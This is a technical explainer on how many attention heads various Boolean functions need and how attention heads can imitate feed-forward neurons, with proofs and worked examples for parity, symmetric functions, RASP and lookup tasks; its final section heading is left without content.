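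Two heads would produce the polynomial $(N_1 + c\,D_1)\,D_2 + N_2 D_1$, a sum of two products of affine functions. The coefficients of its mixed terms $s_i t_j$ form a five-by-five table. Each product contributes two rank-one tables to this one, so its rank is at most four.

The pointer inputs require rank five. We can isolate the mixed terms by adding the polynomial's values at $(s, t)$ and $(-s, -t)$ and subtracting its values at $(s, -t)$ and $(-s, t)$. Since $Q$ changes sign when all the $s_i$ or all the $t_j$ do, a polynomial with the right signs gives this combination the same sign as $s_j$ whenever $b_j$ is the only bit of $b$ equal to 1. This must hold for every choice of the other $s_i$, so the weight on $s_j$ must be larger than all the other weights combined. A five-by-five table in which this is true for each $j$ has rank five, so two heads are not enough. The proof does not show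 whether three heads are enough.

### Functions of a count

For symmetric functions, whose answer depends only on the number $k$ of 1s, threshold degree gives the exact head complexity. It equals the number of times the answer changes as $k$ runs from 0 to $n$. With ten bits, this gives:

| Function of ten bits | Changes of answer | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| All are 1, at least one is 1, or more than half are 1 | 1 | 1 |
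| Exactly five are 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The number of 1s is divisible by three | 7 | 7 |
| The number of 1s is odd | 10 | 10 |

We can see why fewer heads fail by averaging any polynomial with the right signs over all orders of the bits. The average still has the right signs, because the function gives the same answer for every order. The average is also a polynomial in $k$, with degree no higher than the original's. It must cross zero wherever the answer changes, so the original's degree is at least the number of changes.

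To compute the function with this many heads, we can adapt the parity construction by placing a root only where the answer changes. For "exactly one bit is 1", the score is

$$-\frac{(k-0.5)(k-1.5)}{(k+1)(k+2)} = -1 - \frac{3.75}{k+1} + \frac{8.75}{k+2}$$

which is positive only at $k = 1$. Two heads are enough however many bits there are.

Hsu and Xu independently proved the same count for a model without position vectors. Viswanathan and colleagues allowed position vectors and got the same number, so position information does not reduce the number of heads a symmetric function needs.

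### Arbitrary functions

With enough heads, one layer can compute any yes/no function. Rajaraman and colleagues write the function as a sum of ANDs with whole-number coefficients and give each AND its own head. The parity of three bits, for example, is

$$a + b + c - 2ab - 2ac - 2bc + 4abc$$

A head for $ab$ resembles the two-bit AND head, except that position vectors give the third bit a very low score whatever its value. There are $2^n$ possible ANDs of $n$ bits, counting the constant term, so $2^n$ heads are enough. This can be more than necessary, since the parity of three bits takes seven heads this way but only three with the partial fractions construction.

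Viswanathan and colleagues use a different argument to show that $2^n - 1$ heads are enough. If a function depends only on a weighted sum of the bits with positive weights, and this sum can take $M$ values, then $M - 1$ heads are enough. They prove this by choosing $M - 1$ fractions that, together with a constant, can be combined to match any list of $M$ numbers. With the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, the sum is the value of the bits as a binary number. It is different for every input, so every function of the bits depends only on this sum, and $M = 2^n$.

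Most functions need almost this many heads. For a given input, the answer of a layer with $H$ heads depends on the sign of a polynomial whose variables are the exponentiated scores, the values and the threshold. The polynomial has at most $H(4n + 2) + 1$ variables and degree at most $H + 1$. There is one polynomial for each of the $2^n$ inputs, and a 1968 theorem of Warren limits how many combinations of signs they can have as the variables range over all real numbers. Rajaraman and colleagues use this limit to show that $H$ heads can compute at most about $2^{C H n^2}$ different functions, for some constant $C$. Since there are $2^{2^n}$ functions, almost all of them need on the order of $2^n / n^2$ heads.

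For 20 conditions, $2^n / n^2$ is about 2,600 and $2^n$ is about a million. Counting the bits in a feed-forward layer's weights gave a similar limit for weights of fixed precision, but the limit on heads holds even for unlimited precision. This limit does not identify any particular hard function, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a natural family of functions that needs exponentially many heads.

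### A nonlinear step after attention

All these results assume a linear readout. Hsu and Xu replace it with a polynomial of degree $D$ in the entries of the final vector and compare the result with zero. If $H$ heads and this readout compute a function of threshold degree $T$, then

$$D \times H \ge T$$

Substituting $H$ fractions into a polynomial of degree $D$ and clearing the denominators gives a polynomial in the bits with degree at most $DH$. This degree must be at least $T$, so $DH$ must be at least $T$ too. For symmetric functions, this condition on $DH$ is also sufficient. Computing the parity of 12 bits therefore takes 12 heads with a linear readout, six with a quadratic one and four with a cubic one.

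One head with a quadratic readout is enough to compute XOR. If $y$ is the output of the earlier AND head, then $(y - 0.005)(0.5 - y)$ is positive only when exactly one bit is 1.

A nonlinear step after attention can therefore replace some heads, but how many depends on the step. With six heads and 12 bits, Hsu and Xu's construction only requires the readout to multiply two entries of the vector. A single unit of a bilinear feed-forward layer can do this, which halves the number of heads needed. Widening the layer cannot reduce the number further, because one bilinear layer followed by a linear readout computes only a polynomial of degree two.

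ReLU is not a polynomial, so it needs a different argument. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) approximates ReLU networks with ratios of polynomials. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons processes the summed output of $H$ heads. The model can compute parity only if $H \times m$ grows almost in proportion to the number of bits, assuming that the head outputs and the network's weights are bounded and that the margin between "yes" and "no" does not shrink too fast. Under these assumptions, a fixed number of heads followed by a feed-forward layer of fixed width fails on long inputs. One head is enough if the feed-forward layer widens with the input.

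### How the theorems were found and checked

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a language-model agent, derived Viswanathan and colleagues' main theorems. The researchers defined the model and the question, and asked for a varied search over proof strategies. In the run they describe, the agent tried 13 families of approaches over 9 hours and 38 minutes, without web search or further human input. It had already obtained the results in an earlier run. The researchers started a separate search for a function where threshold degree is not tight, which produced a 128-bit example and then the ten-bit one.

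The agent also wrote versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. A human expert checked that the formal statements matched the paper's theorems, because Lean can verify the proof of a statement but not whether the statement is the intended one. The agent's log shows that the agent repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and withdrew a proposed bound because an existing one was stronger.

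The Lean verification covers only this paper. Rajaraman and colleagues wrote conventional proofs and used AI tools to improve the presentation. Their exact result for parity matches those of Viswanathan and colleagues and of Hsu and Xu, which is further evidence that it is correct.

### What the model leaves out

The theorems apply to a single attention layer with a fixed query and no feed-forward layer or normalization. If the query depends on one of the bits, as in Hsu's model, each numerator and denominator can contain products of two bits. Hsu proves that parity then needs at least $n/4$ heads with a linear readout. The exact theorem gives a stronger bound of $n - 1$ heads, because fixing the reading position's bit at 0 makes the query constant, and the layer must still compute the parity of the other $n - 1$ bits. For two bits the bound is one head, which is enough to compute XOR when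 one bit is at the reading position.

This argument does not work for transformers with more than one layer. After the first layer, the vector at a position can depend on many bits, so a head in the next layer no longer computes a ratio of affine functions of the original input. Rajaraman and colleagues pose as an open problem whether some explicit function needs exponentially many heads in one layer but can be computed by a few layers with a moderate number of heads in each.

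## How an attention head can imitate a neuron

The limits on a single head arose because its query was fixed and the bits were at other positions. A head can do what a neuron does when the vector at one position already contains everything to be combined, as it does for a feed-forward layer. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves this for neurons with the SiLU activation function, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, also called Swish.

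### One head in place of one neuron

For a neuron with input weights $w$ and output vector $u$, let $x = w \cdot y$ be its weighted sum of the vector $y$ at its position. To replace the neuron with a head, Huben and Morris add a bias token to the text and use a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and to this token. Suppose a position scores $x$ against itself and 0 against the bias token. Softmax then gives the position itself the weight

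$$\frac{e^x}{e^x + 1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which is the sigmoid of $x$. If the position's value is $x$ and the bias token's value is 0, the head outputs $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, which is SiLU.

For $x = 2$, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 1.76. For $x = -2$, the weights swap and the output is −0.24. ReLU would give 2 and 0 for these inputs. Without the bias token, the position's attention weight on itself would be 1 for every $x$, and the head would be linear.

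The weight matrices cannot produce these scores directly, because a position's score against itself is the product of two quantities that both depend on $y$. Huben and Morris instead use a score of 0 for the position itself and $-x$ for the bias token, which gives the same weights because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. They give every vector an extra entry, which is 1 for the bias token and 0 for all other tokens. The query is $x$ and the key is minus the extra entry, which produces the two scores. The bias token's other entries are all 0, so its value is 0.

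This head's query, key and value have one entry each. The query and the value both use $w$, the output projection is $u$, and the key is the same for every head. The head therefore stores the same two vectors as the neuron.

Multiplying the score by a constant $k$ and leaving the value alone changes the output to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(kx)$, which approaches ReLU as $k$ grows. The largest error is $0.2785/k$. With $k = 1.702$, the output stays within 0.0203 of GELU. To compute AND, set $x = a + b - 1$, with the −1 taken from an entry of the stream that holds 1 at every ordinary position:

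| $k$ | Neither condition holds | One holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0 | 0.99995 |

### From one neuron to a whole model

A layer adds up its heads' outputs, as it does its neurons' outputs, so a layer with one of these heads per neuron computes the same function as the feed-forward layer, exactly for SiLU and approximately for ReLU and GELU. The theorem does not cover SwiGLU layers, in which each unit multiplies $\text{SiLU}(x)$ by a second weighted sum $z$. Such a unit outputs $z \cdot x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, but a head whose value is $z$ outputs $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, without the factor $x$.

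Huben and Morris then convert every feed-forward layer of a transformer in this way and adjust the original heads so that they ignore the bias token. The conversion depends on the residual connection because the new heads write 0 into the extra entry, which would otherwise erase the 1 that marks the bias token after one layer. The proof also assumes that layer normalization acts only on the original entries, whereas standard layer normalization would include the extra entry in its mean and variance.

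Heads can also carry out a feed-forward layer's linear maps and its activation function separately. If the mask lets each position attend only to itself, the attention weight is always 1 and the head applies the linear map $W_O W_V$. An ordinary GPT-3 head has 128-entry values, so its map has rank at most 128. An arbitrary linear map on 12,288 entries therefore takes 96 heads. Applying SiLU to every entry of the stream takes one head per entry, plus one that subtracts the old vector.

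### Writing the mask into the weights

Ordinary language models do not use a mask that limits each position to itself and one other token. Huben and Morris show that the query-key weights can imitate any mask that permits only positions the model's own mask already permits. In a left-to-right model, the bias token therefore has to come first. They append a position code to each vector, with a 1 in the entry for that position and 0 in the others. The query-key matrix can then add a constant $\Omega$ to the score of every pair of positions that the imitated mask permits.

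If the ordinary scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, a forbidden position gets a weight of at most $e^{-(\Omega - 2b)}$. To keep this bound below $\epsilon/N$, where $N$ is the number of positions, $\Omega$ must exceed $\ln(N/\epsilon) + 2b$. For 1,024 positions, scores between −5 and 5, and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\Omega = 31$ is enough.

The constant can be far larger if the scores have no such limit. For GPT-2, Huben and Morris use worst-case bounds on the weights and vector lengths and get about 1.6 billion. They derive a bound of 64 for the query-key matrix but put 8 into the formula; with 64, the result is about 13 billion. A constant this large would not work in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers near 1.6 billion are 128 apart. The scores $\Omega$ and $\Omega - x$ would usually round to the same number, so both weights would be 0.5 and the head would output $x/2$, a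 linear function. Huben and Morris also expect large constants to interfere with training, particularly with regularization methods that penalize large weights.

### The price in heads and width

Imitating each hidden neuron requires one attention head. A GPT-3 layer has 49,152 hidden neurons, so it would need 49,152 one-dimensional heads in addition to its 96 ordinary heads. Across all 96 layers, that makes about 4.7 million new heads.

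The position codes and the entry that marks the bias token also widen the residual stream by 17%, from 12,288 entries to 14,337. An earlier version of the construction used three attention layers for each feed-forward layer: one for the linear map into the neurons, one for SiLU and one for the linear map back. It stored the neurons' values in the stream between these layers, which widened the stream to 63,489 entries at GPT-3's dimensions. The later version needs only one layer because the query and value computations include the first linear map and the output projection includes the second.

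Code for the one-layer version matched a directly computed feed-forward layer to about $10^{-13}$ in a test on random matrices, with 20 tokens and 30 entries per vector. The test did not measure how such errors build up over many layers.

The number of stored weights hardly changes, but Huben and Morris expect the converted model to run more slowly. It replaces large matrix multiplications with many small vector products, and it computes scores that the mask then discards. At a context length of 2,048 tokens, a standard implementation would compute about two thousand scores per position for each of these heads and use two of them.

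Their proof uses one head per neuron but does not show that this is the minimum. However, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) uses the same ratio for the related task of computing maxima, with a layer that computes $m$ maxima using $m$ heads of size 2. The tasks are related because ReLU is the maximum of $x$ and 0.

### Universal approximation with attention alone

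Since a wide enough ReLU layer can approximate any continuous function of one vector, a layer with enough of these heads can too. Computing a function of a whole text also requires information from other positions. Yun and colleagues gave the first universal approximation proof for transformers in 2019. Their proof uses attention to gather the information and feed-forward layers to transform it. More recent proofs don't use the feed-forward layers.

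Hu, Liu and colleagues prove in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) that two attention layers, combined with linear maps, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Their building block is a truncated linear function, which returns $z = w \cdot x + t$ if $z$ lies between two limits and the nearer limit otherwise. A linear map first adds columns to the input that act as extra tokens and hold $p$ evenly spaced points between the limits. The head gives the highest score to the point nearest to $z$ and outputs that point. With the points 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a sharply focused head outputs 0.5 for $z = 0.6$, 0.75 for $z = 3$ and 0 for $z = -2$.

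The rounding error is at most $1/p$ of the interval. Several heads can share the points. With $H$ heads and $n$ tokens, the bound becomes $1/((n-2)H)$, which is 1/192 of the interval for 50 tokens and four heads. The softmax adds another error, which shrinks as the scores grow.

To approximate an arbitrary function, Hu and colleagues cover the set of possible inputs with a grid. The first attention layer detects which grid point is nearest to the input, and the second selects the function's value at that point. The first layer uses $d$ heads for each grid point, where $d$ is the number of entries per token. Three tokens with two entries each and ten grid values per entry require a million grid points and two million heads. The linear maps are also less restricted than those in a transformer, because they act on the whole sequence and can move content between positions.

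Small training runs agreed with the predicted rates. Hu and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model on 50,000 examples whose targets came from a ReLU network with ten hidden units, and the error fell as they added points or heads. In a separate test, the trained attention weights concentrated on individual points, as the proof describes, but the researchers had written those points into the keys.

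One head in one layer is enough if the number of added columns can grow instead. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, give each added column a score that is an affine function of the input. These functions divide the inputs into regions according to which one is largest, and the head outputs the value stored for that region. Three constant tokens are enough for XOR. Let the reading position hold $s = a + b$, and let the head attend only to these tokens, with the following scores and values:

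| Constant token | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $5(2s - 1)$ | 1 |
| 3 | $5(4s - 4)$ | 0 |

The output is 0.007 for $s = 0$, 0.987 for $s = 1$ and 0.007 for $s = 2$. The proof that one head cannot compute XOR does not apply here, because both bits are in the query. For general functions, the linear step before the head is again more powerful than a transformer's, because Liu and colleagues use a sum of linear transformations that can mix positions and change the number of columns.

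Depth can also replace heads. In *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks*, Marcotte and Bruna (2026) fix two single-head softmax layers with random weights and apply them repeatedly, choosing only the order, sign and size of each step. They claim that for any number $N$ of sequences and almost every choice of the two layers' weights, these steps can map the inputs to their targets, except for a negligible set of inputs and targets. The number of steps depends on the task, and the match is exact only in exact arithmetic.

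Left-to-right masking weakens this result. The first token of each sequence can attend only to itself, so every layer acts on it linearly. If the first vector of one sequence is the sum of the first vectors of two others, this stays true at every layer. Some relation of this kind always exists when there are more sequences than entries per vector. Marcotte and Bruna show that the network then cannot reach some sets of targets.

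An attention network with untrained weights can compute a function specified entirely by its prompt. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) construct prompt vectors for a one-layer softmax attention network with random weights. The vectors store inputs and their outputs, and the network averages the outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are closer to the query. This can approximate any Hölder function, meaning one whose change is bounded by a power of the distance between inputs. In place of training, the method needs many long prompt vectors and a large hidden dimension.

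Vialard and Boufadène do without feed-forward layers only for finite lists of sequences. Their theorem about approximating all continuous functions puts those layers back.

None of these proofs shows that training would find the weights. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) describes universality guarantees as "often existential and silent on optimization".

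### Whether the construction hides a feed-forward layer

One could object that Huben and Morris have only rebuilt a feed-forward layer and called it attention, because their heads move nothing between ordinary positions and the bias token carries no information about the text. They accept the equivalence, describing a neuron as a one-dimensional head with a very restrictive mask. The objection applies literally to Vialard and Boufadène's experiments, where a small feed-forward network computes the numbers that the attention layer compares.

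The nonlinearity in Huben and Morris's heads comes from softmax alone. Each head still outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and this average equals the SiLU of a weighted sum. So a head can combine conditions even though it only averages.

This construction is consistent with the claim that, at normal head counts, heads do not do what feed-forward layers do. If all 96 heads in a GPT-3 layer imitated neurons in this way, they would replace 0.2% of the layer's 49,152 neurons, leaving no heads to carry information between positions.

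*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* makes the stronger claim that feed-forward layers create feature directions outside the span of the original token vectors and that no stack of attention layers can. The converted heads are a counterexample, since each can write along any output vector $u$. The claim also conflicts with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that attention with a residual connection generically raises the rank of a set of token vectors below full rank. Raising the rank requires at least one direction outside the old span.

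### The hope for interpretability

Huben and Morris mainly hoped to help interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues had made the most progress on models without feed-forward layers, and wrote that a fuller understanding would require progress on those layers. If every neuron is a head, methods developed for heads might also work on neurons.

Early critics objected that the conversion would increase the number of heads per layer in GPT-2 Small from 12 to about 3,000, which they considered too many for the method to be useful on real models. Huben and Morris agree that scale is the main obstacle, but suggest that it may also explain why feed-forward layers are hard to interpret. GPT-3's feed-forward layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but converting them would produce about 500 times as many heads. If scale is the only difficulty, tools that can explain an attention-only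 model with 10,000 heads should work about as well on an ordinary model with 20 heads.

Those tools also reveal little new about a converted neuron. Researchers often study where a head attends, but these heads attend to their own position and the bias token in every text. The split between the two is the sigmoid of $x$, which a researcher can already calculate from the neuron's input. The value-output circuit consists of the neuron's own input and output weights.

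## What the two components compute together

Attention heads can compute what feed-forward neurons compute, but this takes one head per neuron, so most hand-built transformers keep the usual division of work. Attention copies or averages information from other positions into one vector, and the feed-forward layer applies a decision rule to that vector.

### A programming language for transformers

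*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turns this division into a small programming language called RASP. RASP programs work on sequences with one entry per position and have three basic kinds of operation.

An element-wise operation acts at each position separately. For example, it adds [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] to get [5, 7, 9]. The "select" operation compares every pair of positions by a rule such as "equal" or "less than" and marks the pairs that satisfy it. The "aggregate" operation then averages the values at the marked positions. If each position in a three-token text selects the positions before it, and the values are 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 0, 1 and 1.5. (The first position selects nothing, so it gets the default value 0.)

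In RASP, element-wise operations correspond to feed-forward layers, and a select-aggregate pair corresponds to an attention head. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, uses the same correspondence. Aggregation is the only way to move or combine values across positions. Attention can also perform some logic, because the rule in a select operation is a condition on two positions, and a program can join two selections with "and" or "or".

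Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for several tasks, counted the layers and heads each program needed, and trained transformers of that size. Their program for reversing a text needs two layers, because each position has to compute the length of the text before it can fetch the token at the opposite end. Trained models averaged 99.9% accuracy on this task with two layers and 23.1% with one.

Weiss and colleagues' sorting program also needs two layers, but one-layer models reached 99.0% accuracy. Attention in these models was nearly uniform, so Weiss and colleagues infer that the head counted how often each token occurred and that each position then worked out locally which token belonged there. This works because the alphabet is small.

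RASP also suggests why the order of layers matters. Weiss and colleagues cite experiments by Press and colleagues in which language models got worse when more of the feed-forward layers came early, and better when more of the attention layers did, as long as the two kinds alternated in the middle. Before any attention, a position holds only its own token, so repeated element-wise operations have little information to use.

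### Counting and then testing the count

Suppose a model must decide whether exactly three of eight bits are 1. If a head's query matrix is zero, every score is 0 and every position gets a weight of 1/8. With the bits as values, the head outputs $y = k/8$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. Three neurons can then test the count:

$$\text{ReLU}(8y - 2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(8y - 3) + \text{ReLU}(8y - 4)$$

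| Number of 1s | Head output $y$ | Three neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 3, 2, 1 | 0 |

The result is also 0 for all other counts. With only a linear readout, this test would require two heads. The model needs no neurons to test whether more than half of the bits are 1, because a readout can compare $y$ with 0.5.

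The same head, followed by the $n$ parity neurons described earlier, computes parity. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) describe a similar 1986 network by Rumelhart and colleagues in which every unit applies a threshold instead of ReLU.

These neurons work for only one text length. Six 1s among 16 bits also give $y = 0.375$, and no feed-forward layer can recover the count from $y$ alone. A start token solves this problem if its value has a 1 in a separate entry where all other tokens have a 0, because the same head then also outputs $1/n$, where $n$ now includes the start token. The neurons can then compare $k/n$ with $3/n$, although their result is $1/n$ instead of 1.

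A start token also helps a head count the matches for a particular token. If the head attends equally to the start token and to $m$ matching tokens, the start token gets weight $1/(m+1)$, from which a feed-forward layer can work out $m$. Weiss and colleagues' program for counting how often each token occurs needs one head with a start token and two without. The models they trained without a start token averaged 99.9% accuracy with two heads and 91.9% with one.

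### Parity in full transformers

Michael Hahn's dilution result, described earlier, comes from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), which studies parity and nested brackets. The paper first considers hard attention, where each head attends to a single position. Hahn proves that for any such transformer, fixing a small share of the bits can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the text is. Suppose a head attends to the leftmost 1, or to the first bit if every bit is 0. Setting the first bit to 1 makes the head attend to it whatever the other bits are. Hahn shows how to do this for all heads in a layer at once and repeats the argument layer by layer.

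A transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot compute parity for long inputs, because parity depends on every bit. The proof allows any computation at each position between attention steps, so even an unlimited feed-forward layer would not help. By contrast, hard attention can test whether all bits are 1, because a head can attend to a 0 if there is one.

For softmax attention, Hahn proves only that changing one bit changes the final vector by an amount of order $1/n$. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the model must give opposite answers for two nearly identical vectors. Its confidence in either answer falls toward 50% as the text grows, but it can still be right every time by a tiny margin.

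Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that does this, with two layers, two heads per layer and nine entries per vector. Take the seven bits 0110100, preceded by a start token at position 0, so that $n = 8$ and $k = 3$. In the first layer, a head with uniform attention writes $k/n = 0.375$ and $1/n = 0.125$ at every position. The position vectors already contain $i/n$. Three neurons at each position $i$ compute

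$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(k-i) + \text{ReLU}(k-i+1)}{n}$$

which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The feed-forward layer has therefore marked position 3.

The second layer tests whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the layer subtracts the second head's output from the first's. If the scores are 1 and −1, an odd marked position gets a weight of 0.220 in the first head and 0.030 in the second. The difference, multiplied by the mark of 0.125, is 0.024, which is positive, so the answer is "odd", with a probability of 0.506. With 999 bits, the probability for an odd count would be about 0.5000004.

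Chiang and Cholak tested their construction on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it was correct every time. They also used layer normalization to restore confidence, as described earlier. But the transformers they trained on parity did not learn it.

They also trained models to report whether the first bit of a text is 1. These models often failed on texts longer than those in training, because the attention on the first position became diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed this, in line with the earlier calculation that scores must grow with the logarithm of the length.

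Chiang and Cholak's parity construction does not conflict with the impossibility proof by Nowak and colleagues, because the construction depends on position vectors and ever smaller numbers, which the proof excludes.

### Why one layer is not enough

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) resolves an open question by proving that no one-layer softmax transformer of fixed size can compute parity for all text lengths, even with a feed-forward layer and unlimited precision.

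Their proof uses average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. For the majority of three bits, the inputs 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, so the average is 1.5. Majority is sensitive only when the number of 1s is close to half, which becomes rare in long inputs.

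| Number of bits | Average sensitivity of parity | Average sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 |
| 10,001 | 10,001 | 79.8 |

Parity on $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, while the average sensitivity of majority grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that no one-layer transformer can compute a function with much higher average sensitivity than majority.

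The first step of the proof is to fix the bit at the reading position, which makes the query constant. Every entry of a head's output is then a ratio of two affine functions of the other bits, as in the earlier proofs. The next step is to show that the feed-forward layer adds only a limited number of yes/no decisions based on these ratios.

This is easiest to see when the feed-forward layer has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons. A neuron is active when a weighted sum of the heads' fractions, plus a constant, is positive. Multiplying by the denominators turns this into a condition on the sign of a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of heads. For a given set of active neurons, the output is linear in the fractions, so the final answer also depends on the sign of such a polynomial. There are at most $2^m$ combinations of active neurons, so with ten neurons and two possible answers,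 10 + 1,024 polynomials are enough to determine the output. Kozachinskiy and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a general theorem about formulas over the real numbers.

The last step of the proof uses Kane's theorem that, for a polynomial of fixed degree in $n$ bits, the average number of single-bit flips that change its sign is at most about $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. The transformer's answer can change only if one of its polynomials changes sign, so its average sensitivity is at most a fixed multiple of this bound, which is below $n$ once $n$ is large enough. The multiple can be enormous, and the proof doesn't give the input length at which a particular model fails.

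In Hsu's quantitative version, described earlier, the number of heads times the number of neurons must grow almost in proportion to $n$. If the feed-forward network has $\ell$ hidden layers of width $m$, then $m^\ell$ replaces $m$ in the bound, so a deeper network might need fewer neurons. Longer value vectors do not relax the bound.

Hsu also considers approximate answers from models that apply a ratio of polynomials to the heads' output. If the number of heads and the polynomials' degree are fixed, the correlation between the model's output and parity on random inputs falls toward zero as $n$ grows, so the model eventually does hardly better than guessing.

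Sensitivity may also explain why transformers fail to learn parity in training even when they have enough layers to compute it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that in a transformer that computes parity on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights cause a large loss. Weights for highly sensitive functions therefore occupy only a small part of the space that training searches.

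### What one vector can hold

One head and a sufficiently wide feed-forward layer can compute parity because parity depends only on the number of 1s. For other tasks, the head has to pass on much more information. Hsu and Xu note that one head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function if the head's vectors have enough entries or enough precision. For example, uniform attention can turn a text of $n$ bits into one number if a 1 at position $i$ has the value $2^i$. The sum of the values encodes every bit, and a feed-forward layer with a neuron for each row of the truth table can then compute any function of them. But a 20-bit text requires 20 bits of precision and up to about a million neurons.

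If the vector is too small to hold the necessary facts, a wider feed-forward layer cannot recover them. Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, measure this capacity as

$$\text{heads} \times \text{entries per vector} \times \text{bits per entry}$$

The size of the feed-forward layer does not appear in the product. The task is to look up a value in a table. For example, if a text lists people and their room numbers in any order, such as "Ada 12 Ben 7 Cleo 31", and ends with "Ben", the model must output 7.

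If each name and its room number share a position, one head can do this without a feed-forward layer. The query contains "Ben", the key at each position contains the name there, and the value contains the room number. Strobl and colleagues represent $n$ names as $n$ equally spaced points on a circle, so each name has its largest dot product with itself. With hard attention, four entries per vector and a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are enough.

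If names and rooms are at separate positions, the task is much harder for a single layer. The score of the token "7" can depend on the token and its position, but not on the name before it, so the head cannot select Ben's room.

Strobl and colleagues prove a lower bound by imagining that Alice knows the list of rooms and Bob knows the order of the names. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must name the room of a particular person. Alice does not know which place in the list matters, so her message has to distinguish all possible lists. With $n$ people and $n$ possible rooms, there are $n^n$ lists, so the message needs at least $n \log_2 n$ bits.

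A one-layer transformer would let Alice send this message. For each head, she could add up the numerator and denominator terms from her positions and send Bob the totals. Bob would add the terms from his positions, do the division and run the feed-forward layer. Since there is no limit on his computation, the size of that layer makes no difference. The product of heads, entries and bits must therefore be at least on the order of $n \log n$, and Strobl and colleagues construct a softmax transformer that achieves this order.

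For 1,000 people, $n \log_2 n$ is about 10,000 bits. A head with 128 entries of 16 bits each holds 2,048 bits, so it would take about five such heads, ignoring constant factors. For 100,000 people, it would take about 810 heads.

Two layers solve this problem. The first layer can copy each name to the position of its room, and the second can do the lookup as before. Strobl and colleagues prove that, with hard attention, one head per layer and a fixed number of entries are enough. In their experiments, small one-layer models learned the easier versions of the task but had trouble learning those with separate positions and unordered names, even for short lists. Two-layer models did better.

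### Two lookups and three tokens

Function composition requires two lookups in a row. For example, a model might be given a text that lists each student's teacher and each teacher's room, then asked for the room of Ben's teacher. A single layer cannot use the teacher's name as a query, because no head has retrieved it yet.

Peng and colleagues (2024) proved that the vectors of a one-layer transformer must grow with a power of the text length to solve this task, assuming that the number of bits per entry grows more slowly than the length. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. It shows that even with unlimited precision, the number of heads, the number of vector entries or the size of the feed-forward network must grow with the text length.

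The feed-forward network matters here, unlike in Strobl and colleagues' bound. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the entire text, so only the computation needed to decode it could limit the model.

To measure this work, the proof divides the text into two parts. The second part determines how the model answers for each possible first part. The measure is the largest number of first parts for which changing the second part can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. A small model cannot produce so many combinations. Neither this method nor the one with Alice and Bob works for parity, because Alice only has to send one bit indicating whether her part of the text contains an odd number of 1s. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga therefore needed the sensitivity argument.

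Matching three tokens is difficult for a different reason. In Match3, a task from Sanford and colleagues (2023), the model must determine for each number in a list whether it and two others add up to a multiple of a given number $M$. Matching two numbers is easy because an attention score compares the number at the reading position with one other number. Matching three requires checking pairs of other numbers, but each number contributes to the head's output separately. The feed-forward layer could check the pairs if its input vector recorded which numbers occur in the list, but this would take about $M$ bits. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues prove that one layer of fixed size cannot solve the task, whatever its precision.

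They propose an attention mechanism that scores pairs of other positions. For the reading position $i$ and two others $j$ and $k$, the score is

$$f_i \cdot g_j + g_j \cdot h_k + h_k \cdot f_i$$

where $f$, $g$ and $h$ are three linear projections of the vectors. One layer of fixed size can then solve both Match3 and function composition. Scoring every triple directly takes time proportional to $n^3$, but fast matrix multiplication reduces this. In their experiments, the new mechanism was clearly more accurate than standard attention on these tasks. The feed-forward network was not the bottleneck, since the new mechanism changes only the attention.

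### What more layers add

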